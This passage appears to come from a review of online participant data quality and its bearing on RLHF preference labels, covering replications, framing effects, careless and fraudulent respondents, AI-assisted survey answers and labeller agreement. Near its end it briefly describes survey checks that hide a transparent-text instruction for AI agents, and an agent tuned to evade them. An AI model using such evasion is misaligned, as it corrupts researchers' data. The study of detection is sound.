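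*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tested 28 effects on 15,305 people in 125 samples, 79 in person and 46 online. Only 15 of the effects replicated, and the median effect size fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. Again, results differed very little between laboratory and online samples.

One of the successful replications was of another framing effect. People imagined buying a cheap item and an expensive one, and learned that another branch of the shop, 20 minutes away, sold one of them for less. The saving was the same for either item. In the original study, 68 per cent said they would make the trip to save on the cheap item, and 29 per cent to save on the expensive one. In the replication, the figures were 49 and 32 per cent.

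A subtler kind of anchoring did not replicate. In the original experiment, people predicted that the United States would account for 58 per cent of a new phone's sales if the phone was called the P97, and 52 per cent if it was called the P17. The replication found almost no difference. The original researchers had used paper because they thought the number keys on a keyboard might act as anchors, so 11 of the replication teams did the same. They found no effect either, which makes it unlikely that the use of computers explains the different result.

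Another effect that failed to reproduce involves a choice much like a labeller's. People read about two parents in a custody case, one average and one with both stronger virtues and stronger faults. Some decided which parent should get custody, and others decided which should be refused it. If refusing is the opposite of choosing, the share who gave the more extreme parent custody and the share who refused that parent custody should add up to 100 per cent. In the original study they added up to 119 per cent, as if people looked for virtues when choosing and for faults when rejecting.

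In the replication they came to 93 per cent, a small effect in the opposite direction. Klein and colleagues did not vary the order of the parents, so a tendency to pick the parent in one position, whatever the question, could have produced that result. This evidence gives a developer little reason to expect very different labels from "Which answer is better?" and "Which answer is worse?", but it would be easy to check.

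### Crowdworkers and national samples

Political scientists have tested more directly whether it matters who takes part, by using MTurk to repeat survey experiments that other researchers had run on random samples of the public. Coppock's *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* (2018) covers 12 such experiments, including ones on gun control, immigration and the death penalty. In most of them, researchers tried to change people's political attitudes by framing an issue in a particular way or giving them new information.

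The 12 experiments produced 40 effects, and the correlation between their sizes in the original samples and on MTurk was 0.85. Of the 25 effects that were significant in the original samples, 18 were significant on MTurk, all in the same direction. Coppock also repeated three of the experiments on new national samples. For the ten effects in those experiments, the correlation between the MTurk and new national results was 0.96. Some of the mismatch with the original studies may therefore come from the passage of time or chance rather than from the workers.

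Coppock cites two earlier comparisons. Mullinix and colleagues repeated 20 experiments and found a correlation of 0.75 between results from MTurk and national samples. Krupnikov and Levine found a correlation of only 0.41 between results from MTurk and the survey company YouGov. The match was poorer when a message was likely to affect some groups more than others. Coppock and McClellan (2019) found that results from another online platform, Lucid, also matched national results well, except for messages that tried to correct a false rumour about an American healthcare law.

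Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) again found a close match, across 27 experiments with more than 100,000 responses. They attribute it to effects that vary little from person to person. If an argument moves everyone by about the same amount, who is in the sample matters little. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it first appeared. In a later correction, *Errata*, Coppock lowered the estimated chance that the 2018 tests would detect variation of 0.2 standard deviations from about 80 per cent to about 60 per cent. For variation of 0.1 standard deviations, the chance fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent.

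An experiment can have the same effect on crowdworkers and the public even if their opinions differ. Suppose 60 per cent of workers and 45 per cent of the public support a policy. If an argument raises support by ten points in both groups, they remain 15 points apart. In practice, MTurk workers held more liberal views than the American public. A preference label resembles the level of support in each group rather than the ten-point change. These experiments therefore give developers little reason to assume that crowdworkers' preferences match those of a model's users.

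### Repeating online experiments online

*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) repeated experiments on MTurk that other researchers had originally run there, so a change of platform could not explain why an effect shrank or disappeared.

They started with 41 experiments published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2015 and 2018, and set up a market in which 162 researchers bet on which results would replicate. They repeated the 12 experiments with the highest market odds of replicating, the 12 with the lowest, and two others chosen at random. On average, they used 3.5 times as many participants as the original studies.

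Fourteen of the 26 results (54 per cent) replicated, including ten of the 12 that the market rated most likely to replicate and four of the 12 it rated least likely. The average effect size in the replications was 0.25, which is 45 per cent of the original 0.56. The market's average forecast was almost the same for these 26 experiments as for all 41, which suggests that picking from the two extremes did not distort the overall rate much. With so few experiments, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33 to 73 per cent.

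Moving from the laboratory to the web cannot explain these failures, because the experiments were never run in a laboratory. The results also resemble those of three earlier projects that mainly repeated laboratory experiments. In those projects, 36, 61 and 62 per cent of results replicated, and the average effects were 49 to 59 per cent of their original size.

The quality of MTurk's workers may still have declined. Holzmeister and colleagues screened participants by their internet addresses and excluded 29 per cent of those who accepted the task, and they acknowledge that the pool of workers may have changed since the original studies. But careless participants shrink an effect in proportion to their share of the sample, and the results do not seem to fit that pattern. The effects that replicated kept about 70 per cent of their original size, as would be expected if 30 per cent of participants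 were careless. The effects that failed to replicate kept only 3 per cent, so almost everyone in those experiments would have had to be careless.

Small original samples are a better explanation. Suppose the true effect is 0.25 standard deviations and a researcher tests it with 50 people in each of two groups. The estimate has a standard error of about 0.2, so it must reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, any published estimate of this effect will be at least 60 per cent too large. Some published effects will not exist. A larger replication will find a smaller effect or none, whether it is run online or in a laboratory.

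### Failures to replicate the effects of thinking about death

A failure to reproduce an effect online is harder to interpret when most of the earlier evidence comes from laboratories. According to terror management theory, people who have just thought about their own death defend their culture's values more strongly. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports five studies that tried to build on this effect and did not find it. Four drew all or nearly all their participants from MTurk. In the fifth, 117 of the 183 participants took part in person.

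Participants wrote about their own death or about another subject, such as dental pain. After a short distraction task, they rated the author of an essay that criticised the United States. The theory predicts that writing about death lowers these ratings. Across the 651 people who rated this essay, the average effect was close to zero, and in one study those who had written about death gave significantly higher ratings.

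The platform may have affected the result. The theory requires a delay of a few minutes between the writing and the rating, but Treger and colleagues could not measure how long workers spent on the distracting task. Some workers may have done similar experiments before. The workers were also older than the participants in most earlier research, whose average age was about 22.

However, the mostly in-person study did not find the effect either, and other researchers have found it online. The in-person result is weak evidence because only 21 people wrote about death and then rated the critical essay, so the study could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.7 or more.

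In all four MTurk studies, people who endorsed American values more strongly gave the essay's author lower ratings. Random clicking would not have produced this pattern, so many of the workers must have read the essay. They may still have written about death without much thought.

The original finding is also in doubt. An early review of 277 experiments put the average effect at about 0.75 standard deviations. A later review found an effect about half that size, and the effect on ratings like these was not robust after correcting for unpublished failures and other problems. An exaggerated original finding therefore seems at least as likely an explanation as a problem with the platform, but these five studies cannot show which is correct.

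Researchers could narrow down why an effect failed to appear by giving the same people a task with a dependable effect. The first Many Labs project in effect did this, because every participant completed all the experiments in one session. The same participants showed large anchoring effects but were not influenced by the banknotes, so general inattention cannot explain the failure. A supervised comparison group, like Weightman and colleagues', would help show whether the setting matters.

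### What a replicated bias means for labels

Failed replications are therefore weak evidence about whether crowdworkers give good labels. Successful replications are more informative, but partly discouraging. When crowdworkers show the framing effect in the disease problem, a psychologist can conclude that they read the text and respond to it as other people do, but an AI developer should also conclude that the workers' choices depend on the wording even when the options are the same.

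Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people to choose between the two disease programmes, described in terms of lives saved. If 64 per cent choose Programme A, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward 0.58 higher than B's. If the programmes are described in terms of deaths instead and 36 per cent choose A, the model gives B a reward 0.58 higher than A's. Asking 100,000 people would make both estimates more precise but would not reduce the difference between them. A developer who used only one wording would see a clear majority and no sign that the wording had affected it.

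Removing careless labellers would not reduce framing effects either. Careless labellers dilute a framing effect as they dilute any other, so if a fifth of labellers are careless, removing them makes the effect a quarter larger. Attention checks can therefore make labels less random but more biased.

When labellers compare two answers, the instructions are the same for both, so some of the influence of their wording may cancel out. This doesn't happen when labellers score answers one at a time, and the television question suggests that those scores could shift with the range of options on the scale. The quotation effect is a reason to hide the name of the model that wrote each answer, which is easy to do.

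The wording of the answers themselves is a harder problem. One answer about an operation might say that 90 per cent of patients survive, and another that 10 per cent die. If labellers prefer the first, the reward model will learn to score that phrasing higher, and reinforcement learning will make the language model use it more often. Length and a confident tone could influence labellers similarly.

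A developer could reply that such biases are small compared with clear differences in quality. Framing has an unusually large influence in the disease problem because the two programmes save the same number of people on average, which leaves little else to decide between them. The shopping problem looks less worrying. Framing changed the share of people who would make the trip from 32 to 49 per cent, but a majority would not have gone either way.

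The Bradley–Terry model shows how much the quality gap could matter. Suppose framing raises or lowers the reward difference by 0.58, as in the disease problem. The table shows how often labellers would then choose the better answer.

| Reward difference without framing | No framing | Framing favours the better answer | Framing favours the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 82% | 89% | 72% |
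| 0.17 | 54% | 68% | 40% |

With the larger difference, as in the example about the South African president, most labellers choose the better answer in every case, but with the smaller one, the answer most of them choose depends on the framing. The reply is therefore convincing only for pairs in which one answer is plainly better. Two answers from the same model may often be close.

The calculation assumes that framing influences good and mediocre answers equally, which cannot be tested with the disease problem. To test it, researchers could create pairs of answers with a known difference in quality, for example by adding factual errors of varying seriousness to one of them. They could then randomly vary the framing of each answer and measure how large the difference has to be before framing stops changing the majority's choice. They would also need to know how many pairs in real training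 data differ by less than that. If framing mattered only when experts also found the answers almost equal, developers could largely ignore it. But if labellers chose a reassuring answer over a plainly more accurate one, collecting more labels of the same kind would only reinforce the mistake.

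## Careless, practised, fraudulent and AI-assisted participants

Unsupervised participants may not pay attention, may have done the task before, may lie about who or where they are, or may have an AI answer for them. These problems need different remedies, because someone who lies about being a nurse may still read every question carefully, and someone who pastes the questions into a chatbot may pass every attention check. These problems also affect an average effect differently from a single label.

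### Who takes part and where

Most comparisons between laboratory and online results change the setting and the participants at once. Uittenhove, Jeanneret and Vergauwe (2023), in *From Lab-Testing to Web-Testing in Cognitive Research*, varied them separately. They tested 40 psychology students from the University of Geneva in a laboratory and 215 online, then gave the same task to 300 people on Prolific and 196 on MTurk. The MTurk workers needed an approval rate above 95 per cent and at least 100 completed tasks. Both groups of crowdworkers earned about $10 for 30 to 45 minutes.

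On each of 70 trials, participants saw four letters, one at a time, in four boxes. They checked four sums, such as 5 + 9 = 16, and then judged whether a letter shown in each box was the one they had seen there. The instructions were to keep repeating the letters in order while they waited. In the last ten trials, participants had to keep saying "mamma mia" instead, which makes letters harder to remember. They had to score 75 per cent in practice before they could start.

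Uittenhove and colleagues checked each person's data in three steps. First, they removed people with unusual data, such as very low accuracy or many implausibly fast responses. Among the rest, they looked for people whose memory was no worse while they said "mamma mia", and then for people who responded no faster to the first letter than to the others. Someone running through the list in order should respond fastest to the first letter.

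| | Students, laboratory | Students, online | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual data | 7.5% | 8.4% | 9.3% | 17.3% |
| No "mamma mia" effect | 0% | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42% |
| No first-letter advantage | 5.4% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 27.7% |
| Passed all three checks | 87.6% | 72.6% | 71.3% | 34.7% |

The share of students who passed was 15 percentage points lower online than in the laboratory. The gap between Prolific and MTurk was 37 points, so the choice of participants mattered more than the setting.

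The "mamma mia" figures probably understate how many people ignored that instruction. A microphone recorded the students in the laboratory, but people at home could stay silent and keep rehearsing the letters. Those who did would be about equally accurate in both kinds of trial, so about half of them would show the effect by chance. If so, about a third of the online students and Prolific participants ignored the instruction, as did a much larger share of MTurk participants.

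Uittenhove and colleagues could not explain why MTurk did so badly. They had not restricted workers by country, so some may have struggled with the language, but the same was true on Prolific. A group average could still show the effect, but a developer who took a single label from an MTurk worker would have had only about a one in three chance of getting someone who had passed all the checks.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, which recruited 5,200 people through ten platforms. Companies that run their own panels supplied better data on nearly every measure than hybrid platforms, which did better than marketplaces that pool participants from many suppliers. The panels charged more per person but cost less per usable response. Prolific, which runs such a panel, funded the study and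 employs two of the researchers, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Uittenhove and colleagues' results support the ranking, at least for Prolific and MTurk.

### Attention checks

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it should get right. Some tell people which answer to choose, and others ask about something impossible. *Quality and representativeness of research online with Yahoo! Crowdsourcing* (Seaborn and Nakamura, 2025) cites a review of 3,298 psychology articles from 2022, 55 per cent of which used neither attention checks nor any other check of data quality.

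Studies need attention checks even when participants are supervised. In *More than just noise*, Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026) gave 1,112 Turkish students a paper questionnaire in class, with a research assistant in the room. One item told them to mark "Neutral", and 11 per cent marked something else.

An attention check tests attention at only one moment, but attention varies during a survey. Practice also helps people pass. Stewart and colleagues describe evidence that MTurk workers did better on attention checks than university students, even on checks they had not seen before. Careful people can also fail checks when the questions are confusing. *Careless responding detection revisited* found in two studies that indirect signs of carelessness in the pattern of a person's answers worked better than bogus items.

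For preference labels, a passed check is even weaker evidence, because a labeller can pass it, or a quiz on the guidelines, and still miss an error deep in a long answer.

### How carelessness creates false correlations

Careless participants shrink the difference between two conditions if they are equally common in both. But careless answers can also make two unrelated measures appear correlated.

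*New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health* explains how careless answers produced a misleading correlation in research by Zorowitz, Niv and Bennett. Most people have few symptoms of depression or anxiety, so someone who ticks boxes at random on a symptom questionnaire gets an unusually high score. The same person does badly on a test of thinking, which makes it look as if people with more symptoms think less well.

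For example, suppose attentive people average 10 out of 60 on a symptom scale and 90 per cent on a two-choice test, with no relationship between the two scores. People who click at random average 30 on the scale and 50 per cent on the test. If the standard deviation is ten points on both measures in both groups, and one person in ten is careless, the correlation in the whole sample is about −0.4. A bigger sample would not remove this spurious correlation, but would make researchers more confident in it.

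According to *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure*, careless participants who answer at random weaken the correlations between questions, while those who give the same answer to every question can strengthen them.

A reward model also learns from correlations, in its case between the features of answers and labellers' choices. Labellers who click at random make every preference look weaker. Labellers who save time by choosing the answer that looks longer would train the model to reward length, even if attentive labellers did not care about it.

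### Practised participants

MTurk had more than 500,000 registered workers, but Stewart and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical laboratory drew on only about 7,300 of them. Laboratories' pools overlapped heavily, and about half the workers were replaced every seven months. The median worker reported taking part in about 160 academic studies in the previous month.

Those figures are almost a decade old, but heavy participation has continued on Prolific. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the records of 408 participants, who had made 712,930 submissions in a little over three years, an average of about 1,750 each. The researchers deliberately recruited experienced people, so this average does not represent the whole platform.

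Experience can shrink an effect if it helps participants notice something they would otherwise have missed. Someone who has seen both versions of the disease problem may realise that they describe the same programmes. Stewart and colleagues describe a project that repeated 12 two-condition studies with the same people. Effects were smaller the second time, particularly for people who switched conditions and for those who returned soon. If a third of participants have seen an experiment before and show only half the usual effect, an effect of d = 0.6 becomes 0.5, and the experiment needs 1.44 times as many people.

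Zwaan and colleagues tested nine perception, memory and language effects twice, and the effects did not shrink the second time, so whether repetition weakens an effect seems to depend on the task. Experience can also change participants' answers. In a series of economic games on MTurk, workers' first instincts moved over time from cooperating towards the choice that paid them most.

None of these experiments involved preference labels, where experience could help or harm. A labeller who has judged a thousand pairs knows the guidelines better than a newcomer, but has also had time to learn how little effort they can make for the same pay. If they settle on a shortcut, their choices may become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

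### False identities

Participants who know which answers get them into studies can give those answers whether or not they are true. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* lists warning signs, including email addresses that all follow one pattern, entries from outside the recruitment area, and surprisingly many people claiming to belong to a very small group.

Studies of small groups are especially vulnerable to impostors. Suppose a researcher wants nurses, and 20 of the 1,000 people who answer the screening question are nurses. If 30 of the other 980 claim to be nurses, 60 per cent of the "nurses" in the study will be impostors, even though 97 per cent of the non-nurses told the truth.

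An attentive impostor may do little harm to an average effect, since framing and Stroop effects are likely to be similar in nurses and in people who pretend to be nurses. The harm is greater when a developer pays for labels from people with a particular background. If an impostor compares two answers about drug doses, the label may be careful and repeatable but lack the expertise the developer paid for.

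Identity checks can catch participants who lie about their name or age, but not those who falsely claim to be, for example, nurses. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* describes "bank-grade" verification of identity documents, and Yahoo! Crowdsourcing in Japan ties each account to one verified person and telephone number.

### Three filters for bogus respondents

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, calls people "bogus respondents" if they make no effort to answer truthfully and want only to collect the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compared three ways of removing them from a November 2024 survey of 11,114 American adults recruited from an online marketplace where people sign themselves up.

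The first filter used four trap questions. Respondents failed if they said they used a social network that Pew had made up, received money from a government agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station, or had served on one of two icebreakers. The second was a commercial screening system that asks a few questions before the survey and examines the respondent's device and location. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a national file of registered voters.

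Pew let everyone finish the survey and then calculated what each filter would have changed. It had no list of who was really bogus, so Mercer used three signs of poor data: saying "yes" to at least ten of 15 questions, giving a nonsensical or apparently AI-written answer to an open question, and favouring an option because it came first. (The last figure is an average over 13 questions.)

| Filter | Respondents removed | Ten or more "yes" answers | Poor open answers | Effect of order |
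|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% | 3 points |
| Commercial screening | 48% | 2% | 5% | 4 points |
| Voter file | 64% | 12% | About 12% | 9 points |

The trap questions worked well and removed few respondents, but the "yes" column overstates their effectiveness. They remove people who say "yes" to impossible things, so they were bound to remove people who say "yes" to everything. Someone who always clicked "no" would have passed all four. The remaining order effect and poor open answers suggest that many bogus respondents passed. Commercial screening left similar errors and removed almost half the sample.

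Voter matching made two of the three measures worse. About half the respondents declined to give their name and address, and this half gave better data. Only 3 per cent of them gave ten or more "yes" answers, compared with 12 per cent of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also supplied details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else.

Filtering out bogus respondents did not always make the survey's estimates more accurate. Before any filtering, the survey had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48 per cent in the 2024 election, which was right for Harris and two points too low for Trump. The filters put Harris ahead by three to seven points. The genuine respondents seem to have included too many Harris supporters, which the bogus respondents had hidden by tending to say they had voted for Trump.

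Pew had randomised the order of the candidates, so people clicking at random would have split evenly. Mercer suspects that many bogus respondents name the winner, because those in an earlier Pew study favoured Joe Biden when asked about 2020. Carelessness can therefore push answers in one direction. If 90% of a sample split evenly and the other 10% favour one option by 65 to 35, that option leads by three points, however large the sample. Careless labellers who shared a habit would skew preference labels in the same way.

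### How often participants use AI

The first alarming estimates of AI use came from writing tasks, which are easy to hand to a chatbot. One such task, studied in 2023, had MTurk workers summarise scientific texts. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported use in text-heavy crowd work at almost a third. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites an experiment in which up to 24 per cent of participants still used AI after the researchers asked them not to.

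Sehgal and colleagues measured AI use across ordinary studies. Their 408 participants used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their conversation histories. The researchers compared the times of participants' ChatGPT messages with their Prolific records from December 2022 to February 2026, then used an AI classifier to check whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer.

ChatGPT had assisted with 7,100 of the 712,930 submissions, or 1 per cent, and the rate did not rise over the period. Although 68 per cent of the participants had used it for at least one submission, 21 people (5 per cent) accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. Without them, the rate would have been 0.4 per cent.

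The classifier cannot have missed much ChatGPT use, because participants sent any ChatGPT message, whether or not it was about the study, during only 1.8 per cent of submissions. The researchers had no histories from other AI services, which is a bigger gap because three-quarters of the participants also used one, such as Gemini or Claude, more than once a month.

How people entered the sample could have biased the result in either direction. Weekly ChatGPT users probably get more help from it than other participants, but people who often break the rules may be reluctant to share the evidence. Of 2,884 people who qualified, 767 donated their ChatGPT histories, and 425 of those later supplied their Prolific records. Those who withheld their Prolific records had used ChatGPT about as much as those who shared them. That is some reassurance about bias from withheld Prolific records, but not about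 bias from people declining to donate their ChatGPT histories.

Surveys are a poor substitute for such records. In a separate sample of 2,500 Prolific participants, 11 per cent of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help with a study. A method that concealed individual answers gave 14 per cent. Yet about 63 per cent of the sample used ChatGPT weekly. If 68 per cent of those weekly users had used it in a study, the same share as among the donors, the true figure would be at least 43 per cent. That estimate may be too high, because the donors were more experienced and had more opportunities to use AI, but many people probably forget or conceal occasional use.

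An overall AI-assistance rate of 1 per cent would barely change most average effects. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI assistance in 10 per cent of responses reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, the same reduction as if 10 per cent of participants were careless. But in another simulation AI answers made an effect larger, so they do not always act like random noise.

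### Agents that answer whole surveys

A person who consults a chatbot still takes part in the study, but an AI agent can complete the whole survey alone. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that gave coherent answers and passed attention checks, and he warned that such agents threatened online research. He showed that agents could do this, but did not measure how many were doing it.

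In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents on seven platforms. They first tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. More than 16 per cent of these people failed some of the tests, which would therefore have mistaken real participants for machines. The researchers kept five tests that separated the two groups well. One examined typing rhythm, and another hid an instruction in transparent text that only a machine would read.

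Among the people tested in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five checks, compared with 6 per cent on Prolific (not significantly higher), between 9 and 20 per cent on five other platforms, and 41 per cent on MTurk. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text, so these figures are not counts of AI agents. Gordon and colleagues used Prolific's own detection tool and flagged 11 to 16 per cent of responses on MTurk and at most 1 per cent on every other platform. The flagged responses were poor enough to suggest older scripts rather than modern AI. Retraction Watch reports that Westwood objected that outsiders could not test the tool.

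One agent did evade Zhang and colleagues' tests, but its designer knew all of them and refined it until it passed. Running it cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1, so nobody would have used it to earn money. This protection would be weaker if AI became cheaper to run, or for labelling work that pays much more than a dollar.

### Preference labels written by AI

Sehgal and colleagues did not report a separate rate of AI assistance for preference labels, which are usually both subjective and bounded. Of the assisted submissions, 55 per cent included help with a subjective answer, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. In 53 per cent, ChatGPT helped with a bounded response, such as a rating or a choice from a list. Assistance was also more common in longer and better-paid studies, so labellers who compare long answers may use AI more than 1 per cent of the time.

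Labellers who use chatbots would be hard to catch. Prolific's check for AI-written text covers only free-text answers, and its other check is for AI agents. A labeller who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks the button by hand could pass both. Researchers approved 99.6 per cent of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and where the instructions had clearly banned AI.

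Developers who want to know what people like need labels that reflect people's own reactions. A chatbot's label does not, although it may be correct, and on a factual question it may be better than the labeller's own. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, give the example of a survey about shampoo, which an AI agent can answer fluently without ever having used the product. Similarly, a chatbot cannot report having been comforted by a reply, even if it can judge which of two replies would comfort a grieving person.

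Labellers who consult the same chatbot also stop giving independent judgements. If 30 per cent of labels come from one chatbot and developers collect three labels per pair, the chatbot will supply at least two of the three for about 22 per cent of pairs, and so usually decide the majority. If only 1 per cent of labels come from the chatbot, that would happen for about three pairs in 10,000.

Small teams face a different risk because AI use is concentrated among a few workers. If one of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors had used a chatbot for all their work, and everyone had done an equal share, the chatbot would have produced the rankings for about 800 of the 33,000 prompts. A developer could look for such a person by tracking each labeller's speed and choices across many tasks, much as Sehgal and colleagues recommend for platforms.

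Some developers deliberately replace human labellers with AI. They know which model produced each label and can compare its choices with people's. Crowdworkers' hidden use of AI undermines that comparison, because if a similar model produced some of the "human" labels, the AI would seem to agree with people more than it does.

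## How often preference labellers agree

How often two labellers agree depends on how careful they are, how similar the answers are, how many options the labellers can choose from, and which labels the developers discard before calculating agreement.

### Raw agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It includes agreement by luck, since two people who choose between two answers at random will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

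κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept the same mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose two labellers compare 100 pairs, each picks the left-hand answer half the time, and they agree on 75 pairs. Chance agreement is 50 per cent, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.5. Then suppose they look for harmful answers, and each flags ten out of 100. Chance agreement is now 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, because both leave most answers unflagged. If they have only two flagged answers in common, they still agree on 84 of the 100, but kappa is 0.11.

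In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), people compared responses from AI agents that handle private information and marked whether each response leaked something or left something out. Raw agreement was 78 per cent on leaks and 76 per cent on omissions, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.56 for leaks and 0.12 for omissions. People marked only 16.5 per cent of responses as leaving something out, so chance alone would have produced about 72 per cent agreement on omissions.

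Kappa can also be misleading. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations and agreed on all but one, yet kappa was 0. This happens when one annotator approves every pair and the other rejects one, because chance agreement then equals observed agreement.

Researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC) to measure agreement between scores on a scale. Hedge and colleagues used it to compare people, but it can also compare answers. When used this way, the ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or from error.

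For example, one rater might score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, while another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two would make the same choice between any pair, but the usual ICC for a single rater is 0.77 because it counts the one-point difference in their scores as disagreement. If the answers were closer in quality, and the raters gave them 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, 3, 4, 4, the ICC would fall to 0.40, although the raters would still be exactly one point apart. The ICC can therefore be low because the answers were similar, even if the raters were careful.

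### Figures from early RLHF projects

The best-documented early figures come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI hired labellers through Upwork and two labelling companies, gave them paid training, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed often enough with its researchers. Labellers saw two summaries of a post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better.

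For InstructGPT, OpenAI's screened contractors ranked answers to a much wider range of requests. OpenAI also hired an unscreened second group from the same suppliers to see whether people who had not produced the training data would have similar preferences.

Anthropic was less strict. Most of its data came from American MTurk workers with the Masters badge, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. These workers talked to a model and chose between two replies at each turn, largely using their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful". Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves.

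| Project | Raters compared | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | Labellers and researchers | 77% |
| OpenAI, summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| OpenAI, summaries | Labellers with each other | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Screened contractors with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened contractors with each other | 77% |
| Anthropic, conversations | Crowdworkers and researchers | 63% |

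If raters choose each side equally often, agreement rates of 77, 73 and 63 per cent correspond to kappas of about 0.54, 0.46 and 0.26.

The OpenAI researchers had defined the task, but they agreed with each other no more often than the labellers agreed with the researchers. The labellers' rate was four points higher, but that difference is within the margin of error, and OpenAI had selected the labellers partly for agreeing with its researchers. The InstructGPT figures do not show that screening reduced agreement, because the unscreened group may have judged easier comparisons.

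Anthropic's researchers called their figure poor, though they suspected that the 320 comparisons were atypical. The gap between 63 and 77 per cent cannot be attributed to the use of crowdworkers, because the projects also differed in their tasks, instructions and selection of workers.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. If labellers and researchers had all been equally accurate and had made independent mistakes, the majority would have agreed with a researcher about 78 per cent of the time. The result fits that assumption, but it would also fit stable differences in taste.

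### Recent datasets and the effect of filtering

Raw agreement in some recent datasets is only slightly higher. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 pairs. In *PrivacyAlign*, people's preferences matched 78 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.61.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report much higher agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89) in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chip company Nvidia. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements, such as opposite views on which answer is much better, more than small ones. More than 6,400 annotators took part, and those who judged science and programming answers needed a relevant degree or work experience.

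However, Nvidia calculated this figure after filtering the labels. Three to five people judged each pair, and Nvidia kept the three judgements that agreed best, then dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. This kind of filtering can make even random labels agree. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three of them will always match, so keeping the three that agree best would produce 100 per cent agreement.

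For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier Nvidia dataset, about 1,000 American annotators scored answers on a five-point scale. Kappa for helpfulness was 0.47 in the first round. It rose to 0.71 after Nvidia clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with others and kept only the three closest scores for each answer. It reached 0.79 after Nvidia dropped the most disputed answers. Nvidia and its supplier discarded about half the annotations. Clearer guidelines probably account for some of the improvement, but the published figures do not separate their effect from that of filtering.

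Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, analysed the individual HelpSteer2 annotations, including the disputed ones. They calculated each person's preference from the difference between their scores for the two responses, and found a weighted kappa of 0.39. Kappa was 0.27 in MultiPref, another dataset, where four people judged each pair. These lower figures are a better guide to how often two labellers will agree on a new pair. Filtering may improve the training data by removing careless labels, but it can also remove the labels of a careful labeller who disagreed with everyone else.

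### Agreement by kind of judgement

Labellers agree more when one answer is clearly better. In the summary project, agreement ranged from about 65 per cent for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85 per cent for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers agreed with each other 65 to 80 per cent of the time. People can also contradict their own earlier judgements when two answers are close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who had called one answer "slightly better" chose the same side again only 59 per cent of the time.

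HelpSteer2's annotators scored several qualities of each answer separately. In the first round, kappa was 0.47 for correctness, 0.34 for length and 0.29 for complexity, so they agreed more about facts than about style. Kappa was only 0.17 for coherence, but people may still be able to recognise a coherent answer. Answers in the final dataset averaged 3.6 out of 4 for coherence, which left few differences to agree about.

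It is harder to say how often labellers agree about harmfulness. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked crowdworkers which of two answers was more helpful and, separately, which was safer. It also collected overall preferences that combined both qualities. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people choose the more persuasive of two arguments.

| Judgement | Source | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a response leaks private information | *PrivacyAlign* | 78% |
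| Which answer is more helpful | *Safe RLHF* | 69% |
| Which answer is safer | *Safe RLHF* | 67% |
| Which answer is better overall | *Safe RLHF* | 62% |
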